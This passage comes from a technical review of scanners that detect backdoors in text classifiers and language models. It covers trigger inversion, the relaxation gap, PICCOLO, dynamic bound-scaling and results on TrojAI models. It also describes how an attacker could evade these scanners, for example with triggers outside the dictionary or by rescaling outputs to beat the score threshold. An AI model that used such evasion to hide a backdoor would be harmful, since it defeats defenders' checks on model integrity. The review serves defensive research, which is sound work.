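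The gap is 1 in the clean model but only 0.02 in the backdoored one. In the backdoored model, the best blend and the best token have nearly the same loss, but they are far apart, and the search ended at the blend. A small gap therefore does not guarantee that the search will find the trigger.

Larger models can fail in the same ways because their behaviour on blends of tokens is arbitrary, projecting the solution onto real tokens moves it to a different point, and a search that stays close to real tokens tends to get stuck.

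### Arbitrary behaviour on blends

A text classifier is trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so the training objective does not fix its output for a vector that is 64 percent one token and 22 percent another. Shen and colleagues describe the behaviour of language models over the rest of the input space as "largely undefined". This doesn't matter in ordinary use, because users can only enter real text. But most of the points that a gradient search evaluates are not real tokens, and the search moves towards whatever point has the lowest loss.

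Liu and colleagues point out that if each of the 768 coordinates is a 32-bit number, a BERT embedding can take $2^{32\times768}$ values, or roughly $10^{7398}$, of which only about 30,000 are tokens. Because the classifier is a continuous function of its input embeddings, a blend that is almost entirely one token will act like that token. How quickly this similarity fades as the blend moves away from the token depends on the model.

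An experiment on prompts rather than triggers suggests that it can fade very quickly. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied continuous prompts, which are trainable vectors added to a model's input so that the model performs a task. The model's own weights stay fixed, as they do in trigger inversion. They asked whether a prompt could perform one task while its nearest tokens spelled out an unrelated text. To find such prompts, they minimised

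$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(p)\;+\;\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-e(\text{text})\rVert_2^2}{L}$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $e(\text{text})$ is the embeddings of the unrelated text and $L$ is its length. The second term keeps the prompt close to that text, and $\gamma$ was 0.01 in the main experiment.

The experiment used GPT-2 Large, five classification datasets and 62 texts. About half of the texts were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences from a large corpus. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset of film reviews, prompts trained without the distance term averaged 92.4 percent accuracy. Prompts trained with the term averaged 91.9 percent, and converting them to their nearest tokens reproduced the unrelated texts almost word for word, with an average F1 overlap of 98 percent. Across the five datasets, the average overlap was about 94 percent and the average relative loss of accuracy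 was under 2 percent.

So a vector can be close to the embeddings of a sentence and have an effect unrelated to the sentence. Khashabi and colleagues searched for such prompts deliberately, which shows that they exist but not that an ordinary search usually ends at one. The overlap also depended on prompt length. With only four tokens, it stayed below 60 percent when the prompt had to keep its accuracy. A search for a one-word trigger has less freedom than a search for these prompts, but the ten positions that Shen and colleagues use are within the range of lengths that Khashabi and colleagues studied.

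### What projection does to the loss

Projection moves the solution from $\hat v$ to a real token sequence $t$, and the loss changes with it. If $\hat v$ is at the bottom of a smooth valley, the gradient there is zero, and a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(t)-\mathcal{L}(\hat v)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,(t-\hat v)^{\top}H\,(t-\hat v)$$

where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives. A solution survives projection if it is close to real tokens or if the valley is flat in the direction of the move. In the three-token example, $H$ is 2 and the distance is 1, so the loss rises by exactly 1. For a real model, the distance is often too large for the formula to be accurate, but the same two quantities matter.

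Liu and colleagues measured an example of this in the "immensity" model (model 231 of TrojAI round 6). Projection to the token "lankan" reduced the ASR from 1.0 to 0.25, although the planted word was as effective as the embedding. As in the backdoored three-token model, a good relaxed solution led to a poor token, and the search missed the true trigger.

Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) say in *LMSanitator* that optimising word embeddings directly usually fails to converge or produces invalid tokens, because the embedding space is so sparse. Their scanner still optimises embeddings, but it does so to find backdoors in pretrained language models where the attacker has tied the trigger to a particular output vector rather than a label. It tries to reproduce that abnormal output, which is continuous, so the result is useful without being converted to words. The defender can then watch for inputs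 that produce a similar output, but does not learn the trigger's wording. Most classifier scanners try to recover words, so they must project their results onto real tokens.

### Why searches get stuck near real tokens

Keeping the weights close to one-hot during the search reduces both problems, though it makes the search harder. With such weights, the model receives inputs that resemble its training data, and projection barely changes them.

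If two tokens' scores differ by $d$, both have weights above 1 percent at temperature $\lambda$ only while $|d|$ is less than about $4.6\lambda$. The region where they blend is about 9.2 units wide at temperature 1 and 0.46 units wide at temperature 0.05. Outside this region, the softmax gradient almost disappears, as described earlier. At low temperatures, the loss landscape consists of flat areas, one for each real token, separated by steep walls.

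Shen and colleagues plotted the loss of a backdoored TrojAI model at a low temperature and found many steep peaks. They say that most of the low points correspond to valid tokens but few of these tokens have a small loss, so a search can easily stop at a real token that does not work as a trigger.

The shape of the loss surface also depends on the attack. Wei and colleagues plotted the surface that PICCOLO searches when the backdoor comes from ordinary data poisoning and when it comes from an attack that ties the trigger to an output vector. The surface was much sharper for the second attack, and PICCOLO rarely converged on it. Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to the layers that PICCOLO adds in front of the model. Those layers may contribute, but PICCOLO adds them for both kinds of backdoor, so they cannot explain the difference between the two plots by themselves.

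### Loss curves for a clean and a backdoored model

Shen and colleagues compared four searches on one clean and one backdoored sentiment model from TrojAI round 6. They plotted how the loss changed during each search:

| Search | Losses in the two models | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull at the default temperature | Extremely small in both | False alarm |
| ASCC | Hard to tell apart | Missed backdoor |
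| UAT | Hard to tell apart | Missed backdoor |
| Dynamic bound-scaling | Clearly separate | None on this pair |

The plain search over the hull behaves like the three-token search before projection. It finds a blend with a very low loss in either model, so a cut-off on the loss flags both models as backdoored. ASCC and UAT behave like the same example after projection. ASCC penalises blends and UAT keeps a real token at every position, so neither can return a meaningless blend with a tiny loss. However, neither finds a real trigger good enough to distinguish the backdoored model.

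Dynamic bound-scaling reaches a much lower loss in the backdoored model than in the clean one. This result corresponds to finding $c$ in the three-token example, with a loss of 0.02 compared with 1.

This is a comparison on a single pair of models, published with the method that does best in it. The settings chosen for UAT and ASCC may also have made these baselines weaker than necessary. The plots are better evidence that these errors occur than of how often they occur. (An ablation on 120 models, covered with dynamic bound-scaling below, points in the same direction.)

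### Averaging losses instead of embeddings

There is a continuous objective with no relaxation gap. It treats the weights at each position as probabilities, as GBDA does, and averages the losses of real token sequences. If $\pi_i(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, the expected loss is

$$F(\pi)=\sum_{t_1,\dots,t_m}\pi_1(t_1)\cdots\pi_m(t_m)\;\mathcal{L}(t_1,\dots,t_m)$$

The convex-hull search instead averages the embeddings and measures the loss once, at the blend:

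$$G(\pi)=\mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_j\pi_1(j)\,e_j,\;\dots,\;\sum_j\pi_m(j)\,e_j\Big)$$

The loss at the expected embedding equals the expected loss when every row of weights is one-hot, but the two can differ greatly otherwise. The three-token search ends with probabilities of 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14, and the loss at the expected embedding is then 0 in both models. The expected loss is $0.64+0.22+0.14\times9=2.12$ in the clean model and about 0.86 in the backdoored one. No real token has a loss near 0 in the clean model, so an average over real tokens cannot be near 0 either.

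To see why $F$ has no gap, hold the probabilities fixed at every position except one. Each term of the sum contains exactly one probability from the remaining position, so $F$ is linear in those probabilities. It is a weighted average of 30,522 numbers, one for each token that could go there. Moving all the probability to the token with the smallest number cannot raise $F$. Repeating this at every position leads to a single real sequence whose loss is no higher than the original $F$. The lowest value of $F$ is therefore the lowest loss of any real sequence:

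$$\min_\pi F(\pi)=\min_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\mathcal{L}(t)$$

Staines and Barber (2012), in *Variational Optimization*, use averages of this kind to turn discrete problems into smooth ones. The method is based on the fact that a function's average under any distribution is an upper bound on its minimum, as *Adversarial Variational Optimization of Non-Differentiable Simulators* (2017) states. For the equivalent maximisation problem, *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) notes that the bound is exact if the distribution can put all its probability on one point.

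The expected loss $F$ is thus an upper bound on the best real loss, whereas the relaxed minimum is a lower bound. A low expected loss is therefore much more informative than a low relaxed loss. If $F$ is 0.05, at least one real sequence has a loss of 0.05 or less. Since cross-entropy is never negative, each random draw from the distribution also has at least a 50% chance of having a loss of 0.1 or less, so a defender could find a good sequence by drawing a few.

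In the three-token example, $F$ is $1+8\pi(c)$ for the clean model and $1-0.98\,\pi(c)$ for the backdoored one. Gradient descent from equal weights gives the correct result for both models: it lowers the probability of $c$ in the clean model, where the loss approaches 1, and raises it in the backdoored model, where the loss approaches 0.02.

Local minima can remain even when the gap is closed. Suppose a trigger has two positions and works only if both contain $c$. The loss is 0.02 with $c$ in both positions, 1.2 with $c$ in one and 1 with $c$ in neither. If the second position contains $c$ with probability $q$, the slope of $F$ with respect to the probability of $c$ in the first position is $0.2-1.38q$. Descent raises the probability of $c$ in the first position only if $q$ is above about 0.145. If all tokens start out equally likely, $q$ starts at about 0.33 with a three-token vocabulary,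 and the search finds the trigger. With BERT's vocabulary, $q$ starts at about 0.00003, and the search moves away from the trigger.

The larger obstacle is the amount of computation. The exact sum has $30{,}522^m$ terms, and a defender who could calculate them all would already know the best trigger. The defender can instead estimate the gradient of $F$ from random draws, using only the loss of each draw, but useful draws are very rare at the start. If only one token works and all tokens are equally likely, it comes up once in 30,522 draws on average.

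### What Gumbel-softmax gives up

Gumbel-softmax reduces the computation needed for the estimate by replacing each random token with a random blend of tokens that is close to one-hot. The gradient can pass through the blend, so one sample provides information about every token in the vocabulary. But the search no longer minimises the exact expected loss.

GBDA's stated objective, the exact expected loss $F$, is a smooth function of the scores. Guo and colleagues call it non-differentiable, but only the sampling of discrete tokens blocks the gradient.

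In the three-token example, let $a$ and $b$ have equal scores, and ignore $c$. Every real draw from the clean model has a loss of 1, so the exact expected loss is 1. The average loss of the Gumbel-softmax samples is about 0.03 at temperature 5, 0.33 at temperature 1 and 0.90 at temperature 0.1. At high temperatures, most samples are blends near $z=0$, so the relaxation gap returns almost in full, and it closes only as the temperature approaches zero.

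*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains that the estimated gradient is correct on average for the relaxed objective but biased for the true one. Lowering the temperature tends to reduce this bias but increase the variance, making individual estimates noisier. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* recommends starting at a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero.

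A variant called the straight-through estimator gives the model a real one-hot sample, so the loss is measured on real tokens. The gradient still comes from the softmax, so the blend still affects the direction of the next step. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for this estimator, with low bias and high variance at small temperatures.

### Comparisons with searches over real tokens

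Another way to avoid the gap is to test real tokens without relaxing them. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for large language models, starting from a list of promising single tokens and adding more one at a time. *CSO-LLM*, a later paper from the same group, includes one search over real tokens and another over free embeddings. Both searches use the same score, which combines the classifier's margin with a penalty on triggers that resemble ordinary text of the target class.

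The paper's tests include the one-token trigger "mb", planted in 20 models based on Qwen3-4B that sort questions into seven topics. A search over real tokens recovered the trigger in all 20 models, even without the penalty. Dynamic bound-scaling, PICCOLO and GBDA recovered it in none. UAT, which also keeps real tokens but chooses them with a gradient estimate, recovered it in 12.

This is strong evidence that the relaxed searches missed an available trigger, although the gap between relaxed and real tokens may not be the only reason they missed it. The methods minimise different losses, and the group that proposed the discrete search chose the settings for the others. Liu and colleagues' published version of PICCOLO searches about 7,000 common words, which may not include "mb".

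Restricting the search to real tokens was not enough to reliably recover the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Across 20 models, the discrete search recovered only 13 of the 60 trigger tokens without the penalty, and 55 with it. Much of the difficulty here came from the score, which also favoured words typical of the target class.

For detection alone, free embeddings worked almost as well as real tokens. On the topic models, the continuous version of *CSO-LLM* identified 35 of 40 backdoored models with the correct target label and wrongly flagged two of ten clean models. The discrete version identified 38 and wrongly flagged one. On sentiment models based on Flan-T5-small, the continuous version identified 71 of 80 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models, while the discrete version identified 77 and wrongly flagged none. The paper suggests that the continuous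 search does slightly worse because its vectors don't have to match real tokens.

These results are compatible with the lower-bound argument. A low relaxed loss cannot prove that a real trigger exists, but relaxed losses may still be lower on average in backdoored models than in clean ones. Whether they are depends on the score and has to be tested experimentally. Speed is a practical reason to accept the weaker evidence. On a smaller Qwen model, the continuous search took 20 minutes, while the discrete search took 1,400, or almost a day.

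## PICCOLO: searching over whole words

On the model with the planted trigger "immensity", GBDA returned the tokens "im", "van" and "duty" instead of "im", "men" and "sity". This happened because all three positions developed similar weights during the search, with the same three tokens at the top of each, as plots by Liu and colleagues show. The weights at one position do not constrain the weights at the next, so nothing led the search to put "men" after "im".

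PICCOLO, the scanner they built in response, searches over words instead of tokens. It makes a short list of likely trigger words, without trying to recover the complete trigger, and then tests whether the model reacts to any of the words as a backdoored model would.

### From word weights to embeddings

PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word by a vector $x$ with one weight for each of about 7,000 common words. Two matrix multiplications turn these weights into embeddings:

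$$e = x\,M_{\text{w2t}}\,M_{\text{t2e}}$$

The word-to-token matrix $M_{\text{w2t}}$ stores how the model's tokenizer splits each word. It has seven places per word, because the longest word in the list has seven tokens. Shorter words get padding tokens in front, which normally serve to make the texts in a batch the same length. "Immensity" is therefore four padding tokens followed by "im", "men" and "sity", and "way" is six padding tokens followed by "way". The second matrix, $M_{\text{t2e}}$, is the model's own embedding table.

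If $x$ is one-hot, the result is the exact embeddings of one word and its padding. If $x$ has a weight of 0.6 on "immensity" and 0.4 on "way", the seven positions contain these blends:

| Position | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | padding |
| 5 | 0.6 "im" + 0.4 padding |
| 6 | 0.6 "men" + 0.4 padding |
| 7 | 0.6 "sity" + 0.4 "way" |

The gradient shows why the pieces of a word now move together. If $e_{j,p}$ is the embedding of word $j$'s token at position $p$, and $g_p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, then

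$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j}=\sum_{p=1}^{7}e_{j,p}\cdot g_p$$

The word "immensity" has a single weight, and the gradient of that weight sums the effects of the word's pieces. Raising the weight raises "im", "men" and "sity" by the same amount, each in its own position. The string "im", "van", "duty" has no weight, so the search cannot return it. With this encoding, the three correct pieces rose together on the "immensity" model, and PICCOLO recovered the planted trigger.

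The relaxation gap remains, since a blend of several words can have a low loss even when none of them does on its own. But every candidate on the final list is a word that someone could type. Retokenization is also less of a problem than in GBDA, because the matrix contains the tokenizer's split of each word.

A defender could search for a one-word trigger without gradients by trying every word on the list, which takes 7,000 × 20 = 140,000 classifications per label. Trying all 24.5 million pairs would take 490 million, so the gradient search is mainly useful for phrases.

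Round 5 had 357 models whose triggers contained words of more than one token. GBDA missed 197 of them, and PICCOLO detected 160 of those 197. Round 6 had 187 such models. GBDA missed 70, and PICCOLO detected 59 of those. These counts compare two complete scanners, so the extra detections cannot all be attributed to the encoding.

### The padding assumption

Liu and colleagues call the rewritten model equivalent to the original, assuming that padding tokens do not affect its behaviour. That assumption is nearly true in normal use, because the software supplies a mask that makes the model ignore padding, but it is less obviously true here.

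The effect of visible padding on one attention head (a part of a transformer that averages information from different positions) is easy to calculate. The head gives each position a score and weights it by the exponential of that score. Let $Z$ be the sum of these exponentials over the real tokens and $Z_p$ the sum over the padding. If $h$ is the head's output without padding and $\bar v_p$ is the average of what the padding positions contribute, the output $h'$ with padding satisfies

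$$h'-h=\frac{Z_p}{Z+Z_p}\,(\bar v_p-h)$$

This follows from the two outputs that *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares. A mask sets the padding scores to minus infinity, which makes $Z_p$ zero and removes the effect. Without a mask, the size of the shift depends on how many padding tokens there are and on their scores relative to those of the real tokens. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) identifies the same two factors.

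Suppose a text has 20 words of one token each, and each word takes up seven positions. The text then contains 120 padding tokens. If the padding tokens have the same scores as the words, they receive 86 percent of the head's attention. If their scores are lower by 5, they receive about 4 percent.

An ordinary mask doesn't fully solve the problem during the search. In the blend of "immensity" and "way" above, position 5 holds "im" for "immensity" and padding for "way", so the mask is wrong for one of the words whether or not it hides that position. Masking also leaves later words at higher position numbers unless the software renumbers them, and BERT uses those numbers to represent word order.

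Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, measured how unmasked padding affects ten chat models. They put up to 128 padding tokens in front of a prompt and set the mask so that the model treated them as real input. Two Llama 2 models and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave much worse answers with four or more padding tokens. When asked whether it was human, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model returned nothing with eight padding tokens and gibberish with sixteen. The Gemma models hardly changed. These models generate text and are much larger than the classifiers in TrojAI, so the results do not carry over directly, but they show that the assumption can hold for one model and fail badly for another.

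A defender can check it with little computation by running her clean samples through both versions of the classifier and comparing the labels. She can also limit the damage by measuring the final ASR on ordinary text in the original model. Padding could then lead the search away from the trigger, but it could not make a harmless word appear to flip the samples.

### Weights that need not sum to one

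The searches described so far keep the weights at each position positive and make them sum to one at every step. PICCOLO enforces only part of this. Each weight is a separate function of an unrestricted number $z_j$:

$$x_j=\frac{\tanh(z_j)+1}{2},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}=2x_j(1-x_j)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j}$$

The hyperbolic tangent keeps every weight between 0 and 1, but the weights need not sum to 1. In a softmax, one word can gain weight only if others lose it, and its gradient depends on how it compares with the weighted average of all words. With the hyperbolic tangent, the weights of two words from the same trigger phrase can both rise towards 1 in the same vector. This is useful because PICCOLO searches for only two word vectors, however long the planted phrase is.

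Weights that need not sum to one can produce very large embeddings. If all 7,000 weights were 0.5, they would sum to 3,500, and the resulting embeddings would be 3,500 times as large as those of an average word. Liu and colleagues warn that such values could cause behaviour the model was not trained for. PICCOLO therefore rescales the weights to sum to one, but only every 30 epochs, where an epoch is one round of updates in the search. A full search lasts 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.5.

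PICCOLO delays normalisation because normalising in every epoch, as GBDA does, kept the important words from gaining large weights. The paper's example is model 47 of round 6, whose trigger is "supposing knowingly screaming immune fixer stances". The word "immune" stood out from the other words with delayed normalisation but not with normalisation in every epoch.

Between normalisations, the search can leave the convex hull. Its relaxed space contains the hull and much more, so the relaxation gap is at least as large as before. PICCOLO uses the weights only to rank words and then measures those words' effects separately, so the gap is a less serious defect than it would be if PICCOLO used the relaxed loss as evidence of a backdoor.

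The ranking put at least one trigger word in the top 20 for 21 of the 24 backdoored models in the round 6 training set, while GBDA did so for six. In the worst case, the highest-ranked trigger word was 2,550th.

Because some triggers work only in one half of a text, PICCOLO runs the search twice, once with the word vectors at the beginning of the samples and once at the end. Liu and colleagues also tried random positions within the first and last quarters and within the two halves. Accuracy on the round 6 test set stayed between 0.875 and 0.917 for each type of model, so the exact position seems to matter little as long as the search covers both halves.

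### The four terms of the loss

Flipping the samples is only one of the search's aims. With target label $y$ and victim label $y_0$, the full objective is

$$\min_z\;\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(x,y)\;-\;0.2\,(r\cdot I_y)\;+\;w_3\sum_j x_j\;+\;0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(x,y_0)$$

The inversion loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ has a weight of 1, and PICCOLO minimises the whole objective for each label in turn.

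In the term weighted by 0.2, $r$ is the summary vector that the classifier receives from the language model (for BERT, the output row of the classification token). $I_y$ measures how strongly each entry of $r$ affects the decision about label $y$. The aim is to find words that produce large values in the entries that matter most. Liu and colleagues print this term with a plus sign, but minimising it would then do the opposite of what they describe, so the formula here has a minus.

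The third term reduces the number of candidate words. Its coefficient $w_3$ is 0.1 while more than two weights exceed 0.5, and zero otherwise. The term pushes every weight down equally, so a word keeps a high weight only if it lowers the other terms enough. The accompanying text describes the goal as a single weight above 0.5, which would fit the formula if the count covers both word vectors.

The last term uses a clean model trained on the same dataset, if the defender has one. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(x,y_0)$ is that model's cross-entropy towards the victim label, so it is low when the candidate leaves the clean model's answer unchanged. In a search for words that turn positive reviews negative, "dreadful" might flip the suspect model easily, but it would flip the clean one too. If the clean model then gives "positive" a probability of 1 percent, the penalty is $0.5\times4.6=2.3$. A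 planted word such as "immensity" might leave that probability at 99 percent, with a penalty of about 0.005.

This helps with words that legitimately change the label, but needing a reference model is a demanding requirement. *CSO-LLM* points out that defences needing clean models have a problem: a defender who has a clean model for the task could use it instead of the suspect one. This objection is weaker if the clean model is old or inaccurate and the suspect model is better. Liu and colleagues make the term optional.

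### Testing single words and pairs

After the search, PICCOLO takes the ten words with the highest weights from each of the two vectors, or twenty from each if the classifier is based on GPT. It inserts each word and each pair of words into the clean samples, and reports a backdoor if any word or pair has an ASR above 0.9. With 20 samples, at least 19 must change label.

Twenty candidate words form 190 unordered pairs, so the test takes about 4,200 classifications per label. It takes its measurements directly on real words, and it works well when one or two words from the trigger are enough to activate the backdoor.

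For long trigger phrases, one or two words are often not enough. Model 22 in round 6 has the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it has a high ASR. The three words "discern belief commentator" do, but the search ranked "commentator" only 330th. Finding the combination by brute force would mean testing every set of three among the top 330 words. Even ignoring word order, that is about 5.9 million sets, or 119 million classifications on 20 samples.

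Beam search would take less computation, but Liu and colleagues found that it had limited success. On model 22, beam search drops "discern" at the start because other words have a higher ASR on their own. PICCOLO therefore has to detect a backdoor from a fragment of the trigger that does not activate it.

### Word discriminativity analysis

The fallback examines the model's internals to test whether the classifier's decision depends on the same features that indicate a particular word is present. Liu and colleagues base this test on two hypotheses.

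**Hypothesis 1: a word's presence can be detected linearly from the summary vector.** For any word $w$, a linear model, usually called a linear probe, should be able to predict from the summary vector $c$ whether $w$ is in the text. The probe computes $\theta_w\cdot c+b$ and predicts that $w$ is present if the result is positive. The weights $\theta_w$ show which entries of $c$ the word raises or lowers.

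To test this, Liu and colleagues took 2,000 random sentences from Amazon reviews and inserted a word at a random position in each. They added 2,000 sentences without the word, trained a probe on 3,600 of the 4,000 examples and tested it on the other 400. Accuracy averaged over 90 percent across 500 random words with BERT, and results with GPT were similar.

This is good evidence that a linear probe can detect an inserted word, but weaker evidence that it can identify which word was inserted. Only the positive examples contain an insertion, so a probe could do well just by detecting that something is out of place. Inserting a different word into each negative example would have distinguished between these two explanations.

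**Hypothesis 2 is that a backdoored classifier resembles a probe for its trigger words.** The attacker's poisoned data consist of texts with the trigger, labelled with the target class, and texts without it, labelled with the victim class. If $w$ is part of the trigger, this is almost the dataset used to train the probe for $w$, so the classifier should learn to rely on similar features. The dot product $\theta_w\cdot\beta$ should then be large, where $\beta$ is the weight vector of a linear approximation of the classifier.

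The argument is plausible for a short trigger. With a long phrase, the classifier can learn from any of the words or from their combination, so the resemblance may hold for only some of the words. The classifier's normal task also trains it to respond to words that nobody planted. For example, a clean sentiment model should respond strongly to "dreadful". Liu and colleagues call both statements hypotheses and support them with experiments.

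#### How PICCOLO computes the score

For each candidate word, PICCOLO trains a probe on the suspect model's summary vectors. The training requires many more sentences than the 20 per label that the defender has, but these sentences can be unlabeled, so public reviews are sufficient.

To find out what the classifier relies on, PICCOLO draws random summary vectors from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. In each of them it varies one entry at a time, trying five values between the smallest and largest that occur in natural sentences. It records the margin, which is the classifier's raw score for the target label minus its raw score for the label it gave the original vector. The importance of entry $i$ is the average range of the margin:

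$$I_y[i]=\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_k\,\text{margin}(c_{i\to k})-\min_k\,\text{margin}(c_{i\to k})\Big]$$

Here $c_{i\to k}$ is the vector $c$ with entry $i$ changed to $k$. If the margin goes from 0 to 5 as the entry changes, that entry has an importance of 5 for this vector. With 768 entries, each random vector takes 3,840 evaluations of the small classifier and none of the language model beneath it.

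The score for word $w$ is the dot product $d_w=\theta_w\cdot I_y$. PICCOLO reports a backdoor if it exceeds 170 for any candidate word.

On model 22, the search ranked "belief" as the most likely trigger word, and its score was 193. On model 35, which is clean, the most likely word was "ignite", and its largest score for any label was 119. PICCOLO thus gets both models right, although "belief" has a low ASR by itself. Scores for 12 clean and 12 backdoored DistilBERT models from the round 6 training set also separated clearly. (DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.)

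In round 5, NIST kept the language model fixed, so the summary vectors do not depend on the backdoor. The probe for "belief" should therefore be essentially the same in a clean model and a backdoored one, and any difference in this score between the two models has to come from the importance vector.

#### Where the score departs from the hypothesis

The importance vector differs from the $\beta$ of the second hypothesis. It contains ranges, which are never negative, so it does not show whether raising an entry favours or opposes the target label. If the classifier is exactly linear and entry $i$ has a range of $R_i$ in natural text, then $I_y[i]$ is proportional to $|\beta_i|R_i$.

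For example, suppose there are two entries, both with range 1, and $\beta=(1,-1)$. Raising the first entry or lowering the second then favours the target.

| Probe weights $\theta_w$ | Effect of the word | $\theta_w\cdot\beta$ | $\theta_w\cdot\lvert\beta\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,-3)$ | Both changes favour the target | 6 | 0 |
| $(3,3)$ | The changes cancel out | 0 | 6 |

The version with absolute values gets both words backwards. Real models have hundreds of entries and nonlinear classifiers, and the score did separate the models Liu and colleagues tried it on. But this does not confirm their second hypothesis as stated, because a score without signs does not measure the alignment that the hypothesis predicts.

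The random summary vectors are another approximation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these vectors may not correspond to any valid sentence. If they don't, the classifier's response to them may be as arbitrary as its response to a blend of tokens.

The threshold is the weakest point. Liu and colleagues set it empirically, describing it as roughly the largest score that any word has with any clean classifier. Nobody can compute that maximum, so in practice the threshold comes from a sample of clean models, and a new architecture or task may need a different value.

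The score also depends on the scale of the model's raw outputs, which has nothing to do with backdoors. Halving all of model 22's raw outputs changes no predictions, but it halves every margin, so the score of "belief" falls from 193 to 96.5, below that of the clean model. Liu and colleagues tested attackers who add the dot product to the training loss, but not attackers who make this simpler change. A defender could guard against it by putting the raw outputs on a common scale before applying the threshold.

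### Removing one part at a time

Liu and colleagues measured how much each part of PICCOLO contributes on NIST's round 6 test set, which has 240 clean and 240 backdoored models. Half of each group uses DistilBERT and half uses GPT.

| Version | Backdoors missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PICCOLO | 27 | 18 | 0.907 |
| Tokens instead of words | 46 | 41 | 0.819 |
| Gumbel-softmax instead of tanh and delayed normalisation | 66 | 42 | 0.776 |
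| No discriminativity analysis | 95 | 16 | 0.769 |

Discriminativity analysis has the clearest effect. It adds 68 correct detections, nearly a third of PICCOLO's 213 detections, and only two false alarms. It is a useful test on this set despite the problems with its theoretical basis. However, the test models come from the same process as the round 6 training models, so these results provide little evidence about whether a threshold of 170 suits other models.

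Searching over words reduces both missed backdoors and false alarms, but the effect differs between the two architectures. On DistilBERT, searching over tokens instead raises the number of missed backdoors from 14 to 33. On GPT, missed backdoors stay at 13, and the whole loss of accuracy comes from false alarms, which rise from 12 to 26. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to strings of tokens that form no word but still flip a clean model's labels. Only the search over tokens can return such strings.

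Switching to Gumbel-softmax replaces the tanh function, adds random noise and normalises in every epoch, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit comes from delaying normalisation. It is also weak evidence against softmax in general, since the result may depend on the temperature.

### Trigger words outside the dictionary

An attacker who knows the list of 7,000 words can choose a trigger that is not on it. The list comes from a 2005 paper on sentiment analysis by Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, and it happened to suit round 6 well. In all 24 backdoored training models, at least one planted word had a rank in PICCOLO's search and was therefore on the list.

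To see what happens otherwise, Liu and colleagues made larger dictionaries of 14,000 and 21,000 words. They planted triggers from the 14,000-word dictionary in 80 models, using only words missing from the original list. They did the same in another 80 models with words that appear only in the largest dictionary. Half of the models in each group had a single-word trigger and half had a phrase. The table gives the share of these models that PICCOLO detected:

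| Dictionary used by PICCOLO | Word added at 14,000 | Phrase added at 14,000 | Word added at 21,000 | Phrase added at 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 words | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 14,000 words | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 21,000 words | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Detection dropped to around half when the trigger was missing from the dictionary and recovered once the dictionary included it. Tripling the dictionary did not make the search noticeably worse at finding backdoors. But all 160 models were backdoored, so the test does not measure the false-alarm rate, which might rise with a larger dictionary because it contains more words that could flip a clean model's predictions.

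Perhaps more surprisingly, PICCOLO still detected about half of the models without having the trigger words. Related words, or words that share a token with the trigger, may partly activate the backdoor. Some detections could also be false alarms that happened to fall on backdoored models, but only 7.5 percent of clean models in round 6 caused false alarms, far too few to explain the result.

*CSO-LLM* reports a similar case. The trigger "mb" was not on PICCOLO's list, yet PICCOLO detected the backdoor and named the correct target label in 39 of 40 sentiment models based on Qwen3-0.6B, and it flagged none of the ten clean models. With the trigger "Tell me seriously", it detected 32 of 40 models but recovered only 6 of the 120 planted tokens. These runs used a shorter trigger length and a lower learning rate than PICCOLO's defaults. On these models, PICCOLO usually reached a correct verdict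 without recovering the attacker's words, so a defender could not have relied on PICCOLO's list to filter the trigger out of incoming text.

Liu and colleagues stopped at 21,000 words because they ran out of GPU memory, and they expect that PICCOLO could cover all English words with enough of it. But it may be possible to cover more words without more memory. The full word-to-token matrix for 21,000 words and BERT's vocabulary has about 4.5 billion entries. Multiplying it by the embedding table in advance would give the same embeddings and leave only 113 million numbers to store.

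Even a complete English dictionary would leave out misspellings, invented words and strings such as "mb". To find these, the search can go back to using single tokens, which need no dictionary. Liu and colleagues treat the resulting accuracy of about 0.82 as a lower bound for PICCOLO. But they measured it on round 6, whose triggers are mostly ordinary words, and accuracy could fall below 0.82 if an attacker chose strings that are harder to find.

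## Dynamic bound-scaling: tightening the relaxation step by step

Shen and colleagues' scanner, dynamic bound-scaling, searches over single tokens, so it needs no word list. It changes the softmax temperature during the search, which is meant to make the search end at real tokens, whereas PICCOLO tests real words only after its search. The "bound" is a limit on the loss, and the temperature may fall only while the loss is below it.

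### The dilemma over temperature

The search runs smoothly at a high temperature but tends to end at a blend of tokens that matches no real token. At a low temperature, it tends to get stuck at a real token that flips the classifier's prediction on only a few samples.

Shen and colleagues start at high temperatures and then lower them. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the top token's weight is 0.51 at temperature 2, 0.67 at temperature 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.25. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two weights, so the first token has 2.7 times as much weight as the second at temperature 1, 7.4 times as much at 0.5 and 55 times as much at 0.25. A token with a small lead at the end of the high-temperature stage will soon have most of the weight at its position, unless the search changes the scores.

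### Why learning stalls near a single token

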